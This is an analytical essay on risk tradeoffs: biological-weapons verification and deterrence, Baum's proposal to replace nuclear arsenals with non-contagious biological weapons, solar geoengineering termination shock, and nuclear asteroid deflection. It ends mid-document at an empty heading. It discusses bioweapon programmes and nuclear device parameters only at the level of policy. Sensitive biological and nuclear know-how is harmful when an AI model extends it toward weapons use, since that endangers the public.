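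Purpose is hard to verify. An inspector at an enrichment plant can weigh uranium and compare the result with the records, but a vial of bacteria can be grown into a stockpile within weeks, in the same kind of fermenter that a vaccine factory uses. The convention also has no inspectors. States negotiated a verification protocol from 1995 until July 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose defence and commercial secrets. Members have agreed to declare their biodefence programmes each year, but only about half do, and nobody checks the declarations. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

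Six weeks after the American rejection, the *New York Times* revealed three secret American projects. In one, called Clear Vision, the Central Intelligence Agency built and tested a copy of a Soviet bomblet for spreading germs. In another, a Pentagon agency built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available equipment, to find out whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed, and used it to grow harmless relatives of anthrax. In the third, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to reproduce a modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had described, to see whether the American vaccine worked against it.

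All three projects had a defensive rationale, but US officials would have been alarmed to find any of them in Iraq. Government lawyers disagreed about whether the copied bomblet was legal. Some thought it was illegal because the convention's exemption for protective purposes covers germs but not delivery devices. Others replied that nobody had designed it for hostile use. The United States had left the projects out of its annual declarations. Because officials confirmed the main facts, the case is good evidence that defensive work can come very close to the limits of what the convention allows, but it does not show that another state armed itself in response.

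Evidence of such a response is weaker. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the convention in 1972, although the United States had renounced such weapons in 1969. Ken Alibek, who helped to run the Soviet programme and moved to the United States in 1992, said that he and his colleagues believed the Americans were still making biological weapons. That belief may have served to justify the expansion as much as it caused it.

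Research on defences against biological weapons can also supply an attacker. In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a vaccine researcher at the army's main biodefence laboratory, who died before prosecutors could charge him. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The government responded to the attack by expanding biodefence research, which gave many more people access to dangerous germs.

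The same ambiguity surrounds current American policy. *Dr. Robert Kadlec Unveils National Biodeterrence Efforts at DTRA-NDU Report Rollout*, a report from the US military news service DVIDS, describes plans to protect the country from "biological blackmail". Kadlec, a senior Pentagon official, said that the United States fully complies with its treaty obligations and accused its adversaries of bad faith. Foreign governments have no inspection reports to check either claim against. More openness would ease suspicion, but if the United States published a test in which a vaccine failed, an attacker would know which strain to use.

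### Nuclear threats against biological attack

Kadlec is responsible for both nuclear deterrence and biological defence, and American doctrine leaves room to use nuclear deterrence in support of biological defence. The U.S. Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* (2018) states that the United States "would only consider the employment of nuclear weapons in extreme circumstances" and "to defend the vital interests of the United States, its allies, and partners". These circumstances "could include significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", including attacks on the "civilian population or infrastructure".

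The review also promises not to "use or threaten to use nuclear weapons" against NPT members that have none and are "in compliance with their nuclear non-proliferation obligations". But it reserves the right to make "any adjustment in the assurance" as technologies for non-nuclear strategic attack develop and spread.

None of these passages mentions biological weapons, though a large biological attack on civilians would clearly qualify. The 2010 review had tied the right of adjustment specifically to biological weapons, so the later wording extends it to more kinds of attack. The Biden administration's 2022 review kept the option for a "narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks" (Liang 2026, *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*). In March 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators that there would be no new posture review and that the first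 Trump administration's declaratory policy was "very good". In August Colby and the head of Strategic Command confirmed that the policy would not change, according to *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang 2026). India's 2003 doctrine more explicitly keeps open the option of nuclear retaliation for a major biological or chemical attack.

When nuclear threats are used to deter biological attack, biological attack is the target risk and nuclear war is the countervailing risk. The most cited example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had bombs and missile warheads filled with anthrax and botulinum toxin but did not use them. Before the fighting, President George H. W. Bush had threatened severe consequences in a letter if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, and Iraqi officials later told UN inspectors that they had understood this as a nuclear threat. The letter also warned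 Iraq not to destroy Kuwait's oil fields, but Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells. Since the threat apparently failed to protect the oil fields, it may not explain why Iraq held back its biological weapons.

In *The Commitment Trap* (2000), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that threatening nuclear retaliation for biological attacks also makes nuclear use more likely when deterrence fails, because a leader who has made the threat loses credibility by not acting on it. As a hypothetical example, suppose a threat cuts the chance of a biological attack from 1% to 0.6%, and that nuclear retaliation would follow one attack in ten. The threat reduces the risk of a biological attack by 0.4 percentage points and adds 0.06 points of nuclear risk, so it does net harm only if the nuclear war would be more than about seven times as bad as the attack. If the commitment trap raises the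 chance of retaliation to one in two, the threat adds 0.3 points of nuclear risk and does net harm if the war would be more than about 1.3 times as bad.

Biological weapons pose a further problem, because an outbreak alone doesn't show who, if anyone, caused it. Scientists and intelligence agencies spent years disagreeing about whether COVID-19 came from an animal or a laboratory. A government that had promised nuclear retaliation for a biological attack might face pressure to act long before it knew whether there had been an attack, let alone who was responsible.

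### Replacing nuclear arsenals to avoid nuclear winter

Deterrence policy could also shift risk in the other direction, from nuclear war towards biological weapons. In *Winter-Safe Deterrence*, Baum (2015) addressed the risk of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail around the world. Research suggests that even a regional nuclear war could cause one. Deep disarmament would remove the danger, but nuclear-armed states keep their weapons to deter attack and won't give them up without getting something in return. Baum looked for other weapons that could deter an enemy without endangering everyone else.

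Baum put the safe limit at about 50 nuclear weapons worldwide. The world has roughly 12,000, and sharing 50 equally among the nine nuclear-armed states would leave each with five or six. Of the several substitutes he considered, he found three the most promising: non-contagious biological weapons such as anthrax or ricin, neutron bombs exploded at altitude, and nuclear weapons that disable electrical equipment with an electromagnetic pulse. Anthrax doesn't spread from person to person, so an attack would not start a pandemic. In a column for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he suggested biological weapons for threatening large populations and electromagnetic ones for threatening infrastructure.

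The biological option provoked an outcry. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members to develop or hold such weapons for any hostile purpose, including deterrence, and the Chemical Weapons Convention also bans ricin. *The myth of biological weapons as the poor man's atomic bomb* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2015) called the idea a proposal "to start a global biological arms race". If the strongest states declared anthrax a legitimate deterrent, weaker ones could hardly be expected to go without it, or to respect the ban on chemical weapons. Because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, nobody could check that a state with a licensed anthrax factory was not also growing something contagious. The world would then have reduced the risk of nuclear winter by raising the risk of an engineered pandemic.

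Furmanski (2015) questioned whether the weapons would deter at all. Hiroshima, Nagasaki and decades of test explosions showed what nuclear weapons do, but biological weapons have no such record, and their effects depend on wind, sunlight and how quickly doctors respond. A state could make its threat believable by testing them openly, but that would do still more damage to the ban.

Baum did not propose that states use biological weapons, although some early reactions on Twitter gave that impression (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *The "false allure" of biological weapons deterrence*, 2015). He had called his conclusions tentative and "backed only by my limited, preliminary study" (quoted in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *On winter-safe deterrence and biological weapons*), and had urged governments not to pursue either weapon without more careful examination. But he also held that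 if a switch could save civilisation, states should make it. In a later reply to a journal symposium, *Winter-safe deterrence as a practical contribution to reducing nuclear winter risk* (2015), Baum welcomed the criticism and said that it had helped to refine parts of the idea.

Calling the idea tentative does not answer the objection about the bans, because a serious government study of anthrax as a deterrent would itself alarm other states. The critics' argument against biological weapons is strong, but it applies much less to Baum's underlying aim of limiting nuclear arsenals, which requires no biological weapons if states can deter one another with the nuclear weapons they have left. The figure of 50 is also open to dispute, because it depends on how much smoke burning cities would send into the upper atmosphere. A 2018 study from Los Alamos National Laboratory found that far less smoke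 would reach that height than in the models that predict a nuclear winter after a regional war.

The two nuclear substitutes, neutron bombs and electromagnetic pulse weapons, would leave the treaties on biological and chemical weapons intact. But a country attacked with either would know that its enemy had used a nuclear weapon, and might retaliate with ordinary nuclear weapons if it still had any.

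## Simulation: cooling the Earth with reflective particles

Stratospheric aerosol injection would deliberately reduce sunlight to offset global warming. The reduction would be far smaller than that caused by the smoke in a nuclear winter. Nobody has tried it on a scale that could change the climate, so there is no historical record like the one for reactors. Researchers rely instead on computer simulations, evidence from volcanic eruptions, and arguments about how governments would behave.

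### Why someone must keep adding particles

In the most studied design, high-flying jets release sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere. The gas forms tiny droplets of sulphuric acid, which scatter some sunlight back into space. Volcanoes occasionally do the same. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines released about 20 million tons of sulphur dioxide and cooled the planet by about 0.5°C over the next two years. *The Geoengineering Put* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2026), an economic study of the idea, cites engineering estimates of a few billion dollars a year for an early programme and $10–20 billion a year at full scale, which is far less than cutting emissions worldwide would cost.

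Rain doesn't reach the stratosphere, so particles last much longer there than pollution from ships or power stations does lower down, but they still sink out eventually. If the flights stopped, about 92% of the particles would remain after a month and about half after eight months, whereas carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. A programme therefore has to keep replacing its particles, and add more each year if greenhouse gases keep accumulating. It also doesn't stop carbon dioxide from making the oceans more acidic.

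Hartzmark and Shue call the hidden warming "ecological debt", the gap between the actual temperature and what it would be without injection. In their simple formula, warming since pre-industrial times is 2.3°C for each doubling of carbon dioxide from 280 parts per million, which gives 1.4°C at today's 427 parts per million. If a programme held warming at 1.4°C while carbon dioxide rose to 560 parts per million, the debt would be 0.9°C. At 800 parts per million, it would be about 2.1°C.

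### How fast the warming would return

If injection stopped suddenly, most of the warming it had masked would appear much faster than ordinary climate change, an effect called *termination shock*. In *Double Catastrophe*, Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra (2013) cite simulations in which the world warms by around 2°C per decade after a halt. They put this at ten times the rate of warming when they wrote. The simulations assume high emissions, enough injection to offset the resulting warming, and an immediate, permanent halt.

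*The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (Parker and Irvine, 2018) points out that this is the most extreme case, and argues that a shock requires three conditions: the programme must be offsetting a lot of warming, it must stop suddenly, and it must stay off for many months or longer. In the climate models the paper cites, about half of the eventual temperature change happens within ten years of a sudden change in the energy balance, which gives a rough way to estimate the shock from programmes of different sizes. The last column shows how long a gradual exit would take if it added no more than 0.2°C of warming per decade, the peak rate in an optimistic emissions scenario.

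| Warming hidden by the programme | Extra warming in the decade after a sudden halt | Length of a gradual exit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4°C | about 0.2°C | 20 years |
| 1°C | about 0.5°C | 50 years |
| 2°C | about 1°C | 100 years |
| 4°C | about 2°C | 200 years |

By this calculation, warming of 2°C per decade would mean that the programme had been masking about 4°C of warming. A programme masking 0.4°C or less could stop suddenly without causing a shock, by Parker and Irvine's standard. These figures exclude any warming from continuing emissions.

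A short interruption would also do little harm. The particles take months to fall out and the oceans take years to warm, so Parker and Irvine estimate that operators would have at least several months to resume before temperatures rose much. SRM360's *What Is Termination Shock?* gives a longer limit of a year or two. Operators would have less time if they brightened clouds over the sea, another proposed way to reflect sunlight, because those particles last only days.

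### The double catastrophe

A government that understood termination shock would have strong reasons to continue the particle flights. Baum and colleagues therefore looked for events that could stop a programme against everyone's wishes. They concluded that the main danger was a war or pandemic large enough to destroy the capacity to continue. The survivors would then face rapid warming as a second catastrophe.

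If a pandemic killed much of humanity and ended long-distance trade, people in farming regions might manage without fuel and fertiliser, as their ancestors did. But if temperatures also rose by several degrees per decade, a crop that suited a region might fail there a few years later. The survivors would have no climate forecasts to help them choose what to plant and no trade to supply the right seed. Baum and colleagues could not rule out human extinction. They call their account exploratory because nobody had studied how a collapsed society would cope with such warming.

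Smoke from a nuclear war would sharply cool the Earth, adding to the cooling from the injected particles. Once the smoke and particles cleared, the survivors of the nuclear winter would face rapid heating. Tang and Kemp, writing eight years later, found no study that had modelled the two effects together.

Baum and colleagues derive a rule for deciding whether to inject, which considers only the risk of permanently destroying civilisation. In simplified form, injection reduces that risk when

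*r* > *c* × *q*

Here *r* is the probability that climate change alone destroys civilisation, *c* is the probability of a catastrophe that would halt injection, and *q* is the share of such catastrophes that civilisation would survive without the sudden warming but not with it. If *r* is 1% over a century and *c* is 10%, injection reduces the overall risk when *q* is below 10% and increases it when *q* is above 10%, but nobody has a good estimate of *q*.

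The rule also assumes that a catastrophe is equally likely with or without injection. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that injection could make one less likely, since a cooler world might have fewer wars over food and water, or more likely, since states might fight over the injection itself. Because the rule ignores every harm short of permanent destruction, following it could mean enduring terrible but survivable warming to avoid a tiny chance of such destruction.

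### Would a programme really stop?

Parker and Irvine think termination shock is much less likely than earlier writers assumed. A large programme would use hundreds of aircraft at many airfields, so an attacker would have trouble disabling it, except perhaps through a cyberattack. If it did stop, any capable country with spare aircraft could take over during the months before temperatures rose. Cost would rarely be an obstacle. Even at $50 billion for the first year, the 20 largest economies would have to shrink by more than 90% before the programme cost 1% of their combined output. By comparison, the First World War and the 1918 influenza together reduced Europe's output by 13%, and the Second World War by 21%.

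Baum and colleagues partly agree, judging that neither world war would have halted a programme run by a broad coalition, because major industrial countries remained intact. In a 2018 article in the journal *Futures*, John Halstead also considered the termination danger overstated and worried more about conflict between states over decades of injection. Parker and Irvine's argument shows that ordinary disasters would probably not cause a double catastrophe, but they accept that a global nuclear war, an asteroid strike or an unprecedented pandemic could end injection everywhere.

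Tang and Kemp (2021) examined those cases in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, a wider survey that distinguishes four ways injection could add to catastrophic risk.

| Contribution | Example | Tang and Kemp's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harm | Unexpected damage to ecosystems | No known mechanism is large enough, but surprises are possible |
| Effects on other catastrophic risks | A solar storm disables the aircraft | Termination would make the disaster worse |
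| Systemic risk (small stresses that spread between systems) | Changed rainfall raises food prices and causes unrest | Apparently modest, but little studied |
| Latent risk (danger that stays dormant until conditions change) | A collapse releases decades of hidden warming | The greatest concern, if the programme hides a lot of warming |

Tang and Kemp's most troubling example is a severe solar storm, because it could also disable the backup systems. The largest on record, in 1859, came before the world depended on electronics. A similar storm today could cut power and satellite navigation for months or longer, and could damage the spare aircraft along with the main fleet. Tang and Kemp cite estimates of the chance of such a storm in a decade ranging from 0.46% to 20.3%, which imply a chance of between 2% and 68% over a fifty-year programme. They also cite a model that puts the chance of an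 accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.9% a year, which would mean about 36% over fifty years. These figures are too uncertain to establish the danger, though they make it hard to dismiss.

Tang and Kemp also doubt that governments would restart injection just because they could afford to. An extra three billion doses of COVID-19 vaccine would have cost at most $120 billion and brought benefits of about $17.4 trillion, yet production stayed far too low. The comparison is a fair warning about collective action, but vaccinating the world required many countries to cooperate, whereas one capable country could restart injection alone.

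Much of the disagreement is about which programme states would choose. Parker and Irvine note that injection could be small or temporary. Tang and Kemp agree that a small, well-coordinated programme would carry negligible risk, but they expect governments to turn to injection when warming is already severe and international politics is going badly, which would make a large, poorly coordinated programme more likely. Nobody can test that prediction yet, but it suggests that deep emissions cuts are the closest thing to a risk-superior option, because they reduce both climate change and the amount of warming a programme would need to mask.

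If more countries can inject particles as backups, a single disaster is less likely to stop the cooling. But each of those countries could also start injecting without the others' consent, or refuse to stop when the others are suffering from the effects. Parker and Irvine recognise the second problem, warning that poor countries harmed by a programme might be unable to end it.

### Counting the deaths

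In *Impact of solar geoengineering on temperature-attributable mortality*, Harding, Vecchi and colleagues (2024) made what they describe as the first quantitative comparison of the risks that injection reduces and the risks it adds. They began with a climate model that divides the world into squares about 50 kilometres wide. In one simulation they doubled carbon dioxide, which warmed the world by 2.5°C. In another they also dimmed the sun by 1.7%, as a stand-in for reflective particles, and this removed 2.2°C of the warming.

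They then estimated deaths in 24,378 regions, using records of daily temperature and mortality from 40 countries and allowing for age, income and adaptation to local climate. For a world of 11.7 billion people in 2080, they found that each degree of cooling would prevent about four deaths per 100,000 people a year, or more than 400,000 deaths a year in total. The 90% range runs from 1.2 million additional deaths to 2.7 million fewer.

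The effect on mortality also varies widely by place. In Delhi, a degree of cooling would prevent about four deaths per 100,000 people a year, but in Boston it would add about 14, because more people would die of cold. About 65% of the world's population would live in regions where mortality falls and 35% in regions where it rises. In Graham and Wiener's terms, the added cold deaths are a risk transfer, from people in hot and mostly poorer places to people in cold and mostly richer ones.

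Harding and colleagues took their estimate of the harm done by the particles from earlier research by Eastham and others. By that estimate, a degree of cooling in 2040 would cause about 26,000 deaths a year through ultraviolet light, fine particles and ground-level ozone, with a 90% range from 19,000 fewer deaths to 73,000 more. After adjustment for population, the central estimate of the benefit is about 13 times that of the harm.

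That ratio is much less certain than it sounds. Harding and colleagues estimate a 61% probability that the benefits exceed these harms. Even if the particles caused no harm, the probability would be only 65%, so nearly all the doubt is about how temperature affects deaths. They also repeated the analysis with a second climate model, which simulated the injected particles themselves. It gave a small net increase in deaths in the 2040s and a net decrease of eight per 100,000 per degree by the end of the century. Whether a programme increases or decreases deaths may therefore depend on when it starts.

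The calculation omits crop failures, floods, infectious disease and the effects of acid rain, and it assumes that nobody fights over the programme or stops it suddenly. A rough estimate shows how much conflict or a sudden stop could matter. Preventing 400,000 deaths a year for fifty years would save 20 million lives. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity in 2080 would kill nearly 1.2 billion people. If the programme raised the chance of such a catastrophe by about 1.7 percentage points over those fifty years, it would cause as many deaths on average as it prevented. Harding and colleagues warn that a favourable ratio cannot be enough to justify injection.

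### Who sets the temperature

Countries usually have too little incentive to cut emissions, because they bear the cost while the whole world shares the benefit. Injecting reflective particles creates the opposite problem, because it is cheap enough that one country could cool the planet for its own reasons and impose the result on everyone else. Economists call such a country a *free driver*. *SolACE* (Meier and Traeger, 2022) simulated regions that each pursue their own interests, and found an outcome in which China alone brings warming down to 1.5°C by 2100.

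Other countries might resist a free driver. In a game-theory study summarised by the London School of Economics (LSE), countries can also deliberately warm the planet to cancel someone else's cooling. When they disagree strongly about the best temperature, they can end up in a "climate clash", each spending more to undo what the other has done. The threat of counter-measures is therefore a costly check on a free driver.

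In *Idealized modeling of stratospheric aerosol injection deployment scenarios with two non-cooperative actors*, Määttänen, Ravetta and colleagues (2026) represented each actor as a controller that, much like a thermostat, adjusts its injections to reach its own climate target. They linked the two controllers to a simple climate model that predicts temperatures in each hemisphere and monsoon rainfall. In scenarios where unstable policy made injection intermittent, they found that one actor could end up relying on the other's efforts, or that temperatures swung so much that the actors missed their targets. An unreliable programme could therefore do harm even if it never stopped completely.

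*Identifying stable and effective solar geoengineering coalitions* (Andreoni, Chiani and colleagues, 2025) combines a detailed economic model with a fast approximation of a climate model to assess the stability and climate effects of more than 1,800 possible coalitions. Modelling coalitions reflects real diplomacy better than modelling a single world authority or a lone free driver, because some countries would probably cooperate while others stayed out.

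Yet a thermostat can only turn its injections up or down, whereas a government could also impose sanctions, sabotage aircraft or go to war. Wiener and colleagues add that states might clash over who controls the programme even if they agreed on the temperature. A drought would add to the tension, because droughts also happen naturally and scientists might be unable to tell quickly whether injection had caused this one. The affected country might blame the programme regardless. Tang and Kemp consider injection too imprecise to be an attractive weapon, but such an accusation could still start a war.

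### Investors, carbon taxes and the risk of stopping

Even the prospect of injection could affect the climate by changing what governments and companies do now. In a November 2026 paper, Hartzmark and Shue compare injection to a put option, a contract that limits an investor's losses if prices fall. Injection would limit the damage from warming but also let the ecological debt grow.

They model three worlds: one without injection, one where injection never fails, and one where it has a 0.5% chance of ending each year, or about 22% over fifty years. They make termination fairly severe by assuming that nobody can restart the programme and that productivity falls permanently, by as much as 12.5% if carbon dioxide has reached 800 parts per million. The renewed warming then does further damage.

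In their main calculation, the expectation of future injection raises the present value of fossil-fuel companies by 6.5% and lowers the best carbon tax by about 3.4%. Injection also discourages research into removing carbon dioxide, until concentrations reach 706 parts per million. Beyond a certain point, the risk that injection will halt reverses the effect on fossil-fuel companies, because each extra tonne of carbon dioxide would make a halt more damaging. If investors and governments behave this way, injection could delay the emissions cuts that would make it safe to stop injecting. The wider evidence is mixed. Wiener and colleagues note that many studies found that efforts to cut emissions did not weaken, or even grew stronger.

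Hartzmark and Shue nevertheless find that people are better off overall with injection under a range of assumptions. The result reverses if termination is very likely and also does substantial damage at moderate levels of carbon dioxide. They assumed the 0.5% figure rather than measuring it. More importantly for catastrophic risk, a permanent loss of an eighth of productivity is mild compared with the collapse that Baum and colleagues describe. The paper therefore gives stronger reason to doubt that a ban would improve welfare than to believe that injection would be safe.

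### Small experiments and a private company

Outdoor research has been tiny compared with the programmes in these models. Harvard University abandoned a long-planned balloon experiment in March 2024, after years of opposition. In 2025 the United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed about £57 million to research on cooling the climate, including some small outdoor experiments. Hartzmark and Shue note that the UN Human Rights Council's advisory committee and Germany's environment agency have recommended restricting experiments, and that Mexico announced measures to prohibit them in 2023. Mexico acted after an American start-up, Make Sunsets, released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide there.

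*From Particles to Policy* (May 2026), a paper from Stardust, a company researching injection technology, describes technical tools that would help several states coordinate a programme. Such tools might reduce the risk of conflict, but Stardust hopes to supply the technology and so has an interest in making coordination look achievable.

### From physics to politics

Climate models are most reliable on the basic physics. The Pinatubo eruption confirmed that sulphate particles cool the planet and that the cooling fades when they fall out, so the models' main prediction about a sudden halt is based on well-understood processes. But a single eruption reveals less about the effects of maintaining particles for decades. The models are much less reliable at predicting rainfall in a particular region. *Direct Radiative Impacts of Stratospheric Aerosols on the Tropical Troposphere* (2025) acknowledges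 that models "have struggled to reliably predict" injection's unintended effects. It uses simulations fine enough to represent individual storm systems to study how the particles change tropical rain even without cooling the surface. Better simulations of this kind could show which countries are most likely to lose rainfall.

Simulations cannot show whether a government would keep a programme running through a crisis, because the modeller decides when injection stops. The available evidence comes from other infrastructure. The European Union, China and Russia each built satellite navigation systems although they could use the American one, which suggests that states will pay for backups of something they depend on. But Parker and Irvine also cite the New Orleans flood defences and the Fukushima nuclear plant, where authorities failed to take adequate precautions against serious dangers.

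The risk of war is even harder to estimate, because no country has yet had to live with a climate that another country controls. Even if scientists could prove that injection had weakened a country's monsoon, they could not use a climate model to predict whether its government would demand compensation, inject its own particles or attack the aircraft.

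## Risk estimates and expert surveys: nuclear explosives against asteroids, and views of linked risks

A nuclear explosion beside a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth might deflect it, but governments that kept explosives for this purpose might also make nuclear war more likely. Craters and telescope surveys provide good evidence about the asteroid risk, but nothing comparable exists for the risk of war. Baum (2019) made the fullest attempt to weigh the two risks, in *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection*, but could not establish whether nuclear deflection would raise or lower the total risk.

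### How often large asteroids strike

Small asteroids reach Earth often and do little harm. The one that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 was about 19 metres across and sent more than 1,000 people to hospital, most with injuries from broken glass. *Planetary Defence*, a book chapter from Cambridge University Press, gives these figures for larger asteroids.

| Diameter | Average time between impacts | Share found by about 2022 |
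|---|---|---|
| Over 140 m (could devastate a region) | 30,000 years | About 30% of those under 1 km |
| Over 1 km | 500,000 years | Well above 90% |

The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions*, put the threshold for a global catastrophe at an impact by an object about 1.5 km in diameter. They estimated that such an impact would kill 1.5 billion people, mostly through starvation and disease, though they called this death toll highly uncertain. They also estimated that one happens about every 500,000 years. That averages 3,000 deaths a year, compared with the three million a year that smoking was causing at the time.

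Since then the remaining risk has fallen, because an asteroid that astronomers have found and tracked is no longer a threat if its orbit misses the Earth. *NASA's Flimsy Argument for Nuclear Weapons*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, estimates the effect for objects at least 400 metres across. Before the surveys, the expected interval between impacts was 100,000 years. Once astronomers had found 37% of these objects, the expected interval between impacts by undiscovered ones was 160,000 years, and at 98% it would be five million years. According to the piece, NASA would reach 98% by 2020 if it met its search goals, but the search is well behind. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which began observing in 2025, should be able to detect about 60% of objects over 140 metres.

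Comets are harder to deal with. Those from the outer solar system arrive with only a few months' warning, so astronomers can't catalogue them decades ahead. Sagan and Ostro thought comets might account for as much as a quarter of the serious danger.

### What nuclear explosives add

The simplest non-nuclear method is to crash a spacecraft into the asteroid. NASA tested this *kinetic impactor* method in 2022, when its DART spacecraft hit a small asteroid that circles a larger one and shortened its orbit by about half an hour. A *gravity tractor* would fly beside the asteroid for years or decades and pull it slightly off course with its own gravity. Baum concludes that if states also use such methods, they may need nuclear explosives only for the largest and most imminent collisions.

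Both conditions follow from how far a small push can move an asteroid. If a spacecraft changes an asteroid's speed along its orbit by one centimetre per second, then after ten years the asteroid will be roughly 9,500 km from where it would otherwise have been. That is more than the Earth's radius, so it could turn a hit into a miss. After one year the shift is only about 950 km. A late mission therefore needs a much harder push, as does a mission against a heavier asteroid.

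*Nuclear Devices for Planetary Defense* (Osburg, Blanc and colleagues, 2020) compares kinetic impactors with a nuclear device for deflecting an asteroid about 560 metres across. Changing the asteroid's speed by 6.7 centimetres per second would take impactors with a total mass of about 606 tonnes, which is impractical to launch. A one-megaton nuclear device weighing about 550 kg could change it by 6.5 to 16.5 centimetres per second, depending on what the asteroid is made of. The device would explode near the surface and vaporise a thin layer of rock, which would blow off and push the asteroid the other way. After the spacecraft had measured the asteroid, operators could adjust the push by choosing how close to detonate the device.

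With only a month or two left before impact, even a nuclear explosion couldn't push the asteroid far enough, so the remaining option would be to blow it apart and scatter the pieces. But Osburg and colleagues note that preparing a rocket takes at least a couple of years, so a stock of explosives would not by itself provide a last-minute defence.

Some engineers doubt that nuclear explosives would work this well. A contributor to Aerospace America argues that most asteroids are loose piles of rubble that either a spacecraft or a bomb would break up, and that a failed nuclear attempt would probably rule out a second. According to the Scientific American piece, a nuclear blast is also too imprecise to avoid knocking an asteroid into an orbit that brings it back a few years later. Adjusting the detonation distance may address part of this, but nobody has tried it on an asteroid.

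### An exercise with 13 years' warning

In a 2025 planning exercise, specialists worked through a scenario in which a fictional asteroid might devastate a region in April 2041. The exercise's briefing for decision-makers, set in April 2028, compared three methods. One was an *ion beam*, in which a spacecraft pushes the asteroid with its engine exhaust.

| Method | Main launch | Backup launch | Main difficulty |
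|---|---|---|---|
| Ion beam | October 2029 | April 2030 | Several complex spacecraft, built on a tight schedule |
| Kinetic impactors | July 2030 | May 2034 | Several spacecraft, with effects that are hard to predict |
| Nuclear explosive | April 2031 | April 2033 | Legal and political objections |

Governments also had to choose which way to push the asteroid. Pushing it north required moving it half as far as pushing it south, but if the mission partly failed, the asteroid could hit somewhere along a path with about six times as many people. Kinetic impactors could push it only south. The nuclear mission needed just one spacecraft, and it was the only mission engineers could start preparing before governments chose a direction. According to the briefing, delay might leave a nuclear explosive as the only way to prevent the impact.

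In this scenario, non-nuclear methods were available, but political delay could create a need for a nuclear explosive. Deflecting the asteroid in either direction would transfer some risk to the states along that path, giving them reason to object. Agreeing in advance on how to choose a direction would therefore reduce reliance on nuclear explosives without weakening the defence.

In February 2025, the chance that 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across, would hit the Earth in 2032 briefly reached about 3%, before further observations ruled out a collision. Astronomers then estimated a 4% chance that it would hit the Moon and throw up debris that could damage satellites. A team led by the NASA engineer Brent Barbee, who had written the technical part of the 2020 paper, examined breaking it up with either kinetic impactors or a nuclear explosive. Protecting satellites is a much smaller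 benefit than preventing a global catastrophe, so if states allowed nuclear explosions for planetary defence, they would need to decide how serious a danger must be to justify using one.

### The bans on nuclear explosions in space

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids its members to set off nuclear explosions in outer space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids them to put nuclear weapons in orbit, install them on celestial bodies or station them elsewhere in space. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons makes no exception for asteroids either, but it does not bind the nuclear powers.

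The ban on stationing weapons in space may be the easier one to respect. Osburg and colleagues found no sign that keeping explosives in space would help, and expect it would make missions slower and less effective. A rocket could carry the device straight from Earth once astronomers had identified a threat. Sagan and Ostro presumed that states would relax the bans if civilisation depended on it. That is plausible, but doing so would not make it lawful to test a device beforehand.

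Engineers want a test because existing weapons were not designed to spend months or years in deep space, where temperatures can swing between about −100°C and almost 300°C and radiation may have unexpected effects. But a test could cause much of the political harm. A country might use the data to improve its missile defences or attack satellites, and rivals could respond by building more weapons even if the test was meant only for asteroids. Alexis Blanc, the political scientist among the four, warns that "the 'cure' may well be worse than the disease". Palmer (2025), in the journal *Engineering*, adds that a launch accident could scatter radioactive material in the atmosphere, and concludes that a test in space may never happen. Governments would then have to rely on an untested device in the cases where no other method would work.

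### Disarmament, deterrence and the direction of the effect

Baum wrote in *Should Nuclear Devices Be Used to Stop Asteroids?* (2015) that "at least at first glance" a stockpile kept only for asteroids should not interfere with disarmament, and that the idea merited serious consideration. His 2019 analysis is more doubtful, because a country that keeps nuclear explosives for use against asteroids has a reason not to give them up and could use them in a war.

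The United States has already kept some weapon parts partly for this reason. *Nuclear Weapons* (2014), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, examined how the National Nuclear Security Administration dismantles warheads. The agency had declared surplus one warhead's "canned subassemblies", which are major nuclear components that can contain highly enriched uranium. Until March 2013, it planned to start taking them apart in fiscal year 2015. Officials told the auditors that they were instead keeping the parts until senior officials had evaluated their use against asteroids. In a letter, the weapons laboratories called the component an "irreplaceable national asset".

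The agency was also keeping other subassemblies for future warheads, as insurance against ageing and as a reserve of uranium, so asteroid defence was far from the main obstacle to dismantlement. But the parts held for asteroids were surplus to military plans, which suggests planetary defence did delay their disassembly. The audit is not evidence that the delay affected any other country's decisions or the chance of war.

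Keeping nuclear explosives for use against asteroids probably has little effect on disarmament while the world has about 12,000 nuclear weapons. GCRI's *Accounting for Violent Conflict Risk in Planetary Defense Decisions*, Baum's summary of a 2021 paper, says that the two would conflict only if states had already greatly reduced their arsenals. If they cut to the 50 weapons that Baum had proposed to prevent nuclear winter, a reserve of ten explosives for asteroids would equal a fifth of the permitted total. The summary adds that using nuclear explosives against asteroids could weaken the taboo against nuclear weapons, which might matter much sooner.

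Even if planetary defence led states to keep more nuclear weapons, the effect on war would be unclear. Nuclear weapons make a major war more destructive, but they may also make one less likely by deterring attack. Researchers disagree about which effect is larger, which is the main reason Baum could not determine the net effect. In GCRI's summary of the 2019 paper, he judges, with low confidence, that nuclear deflection would tend to increase risk overall.

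### How small a change in the risk of war would matter

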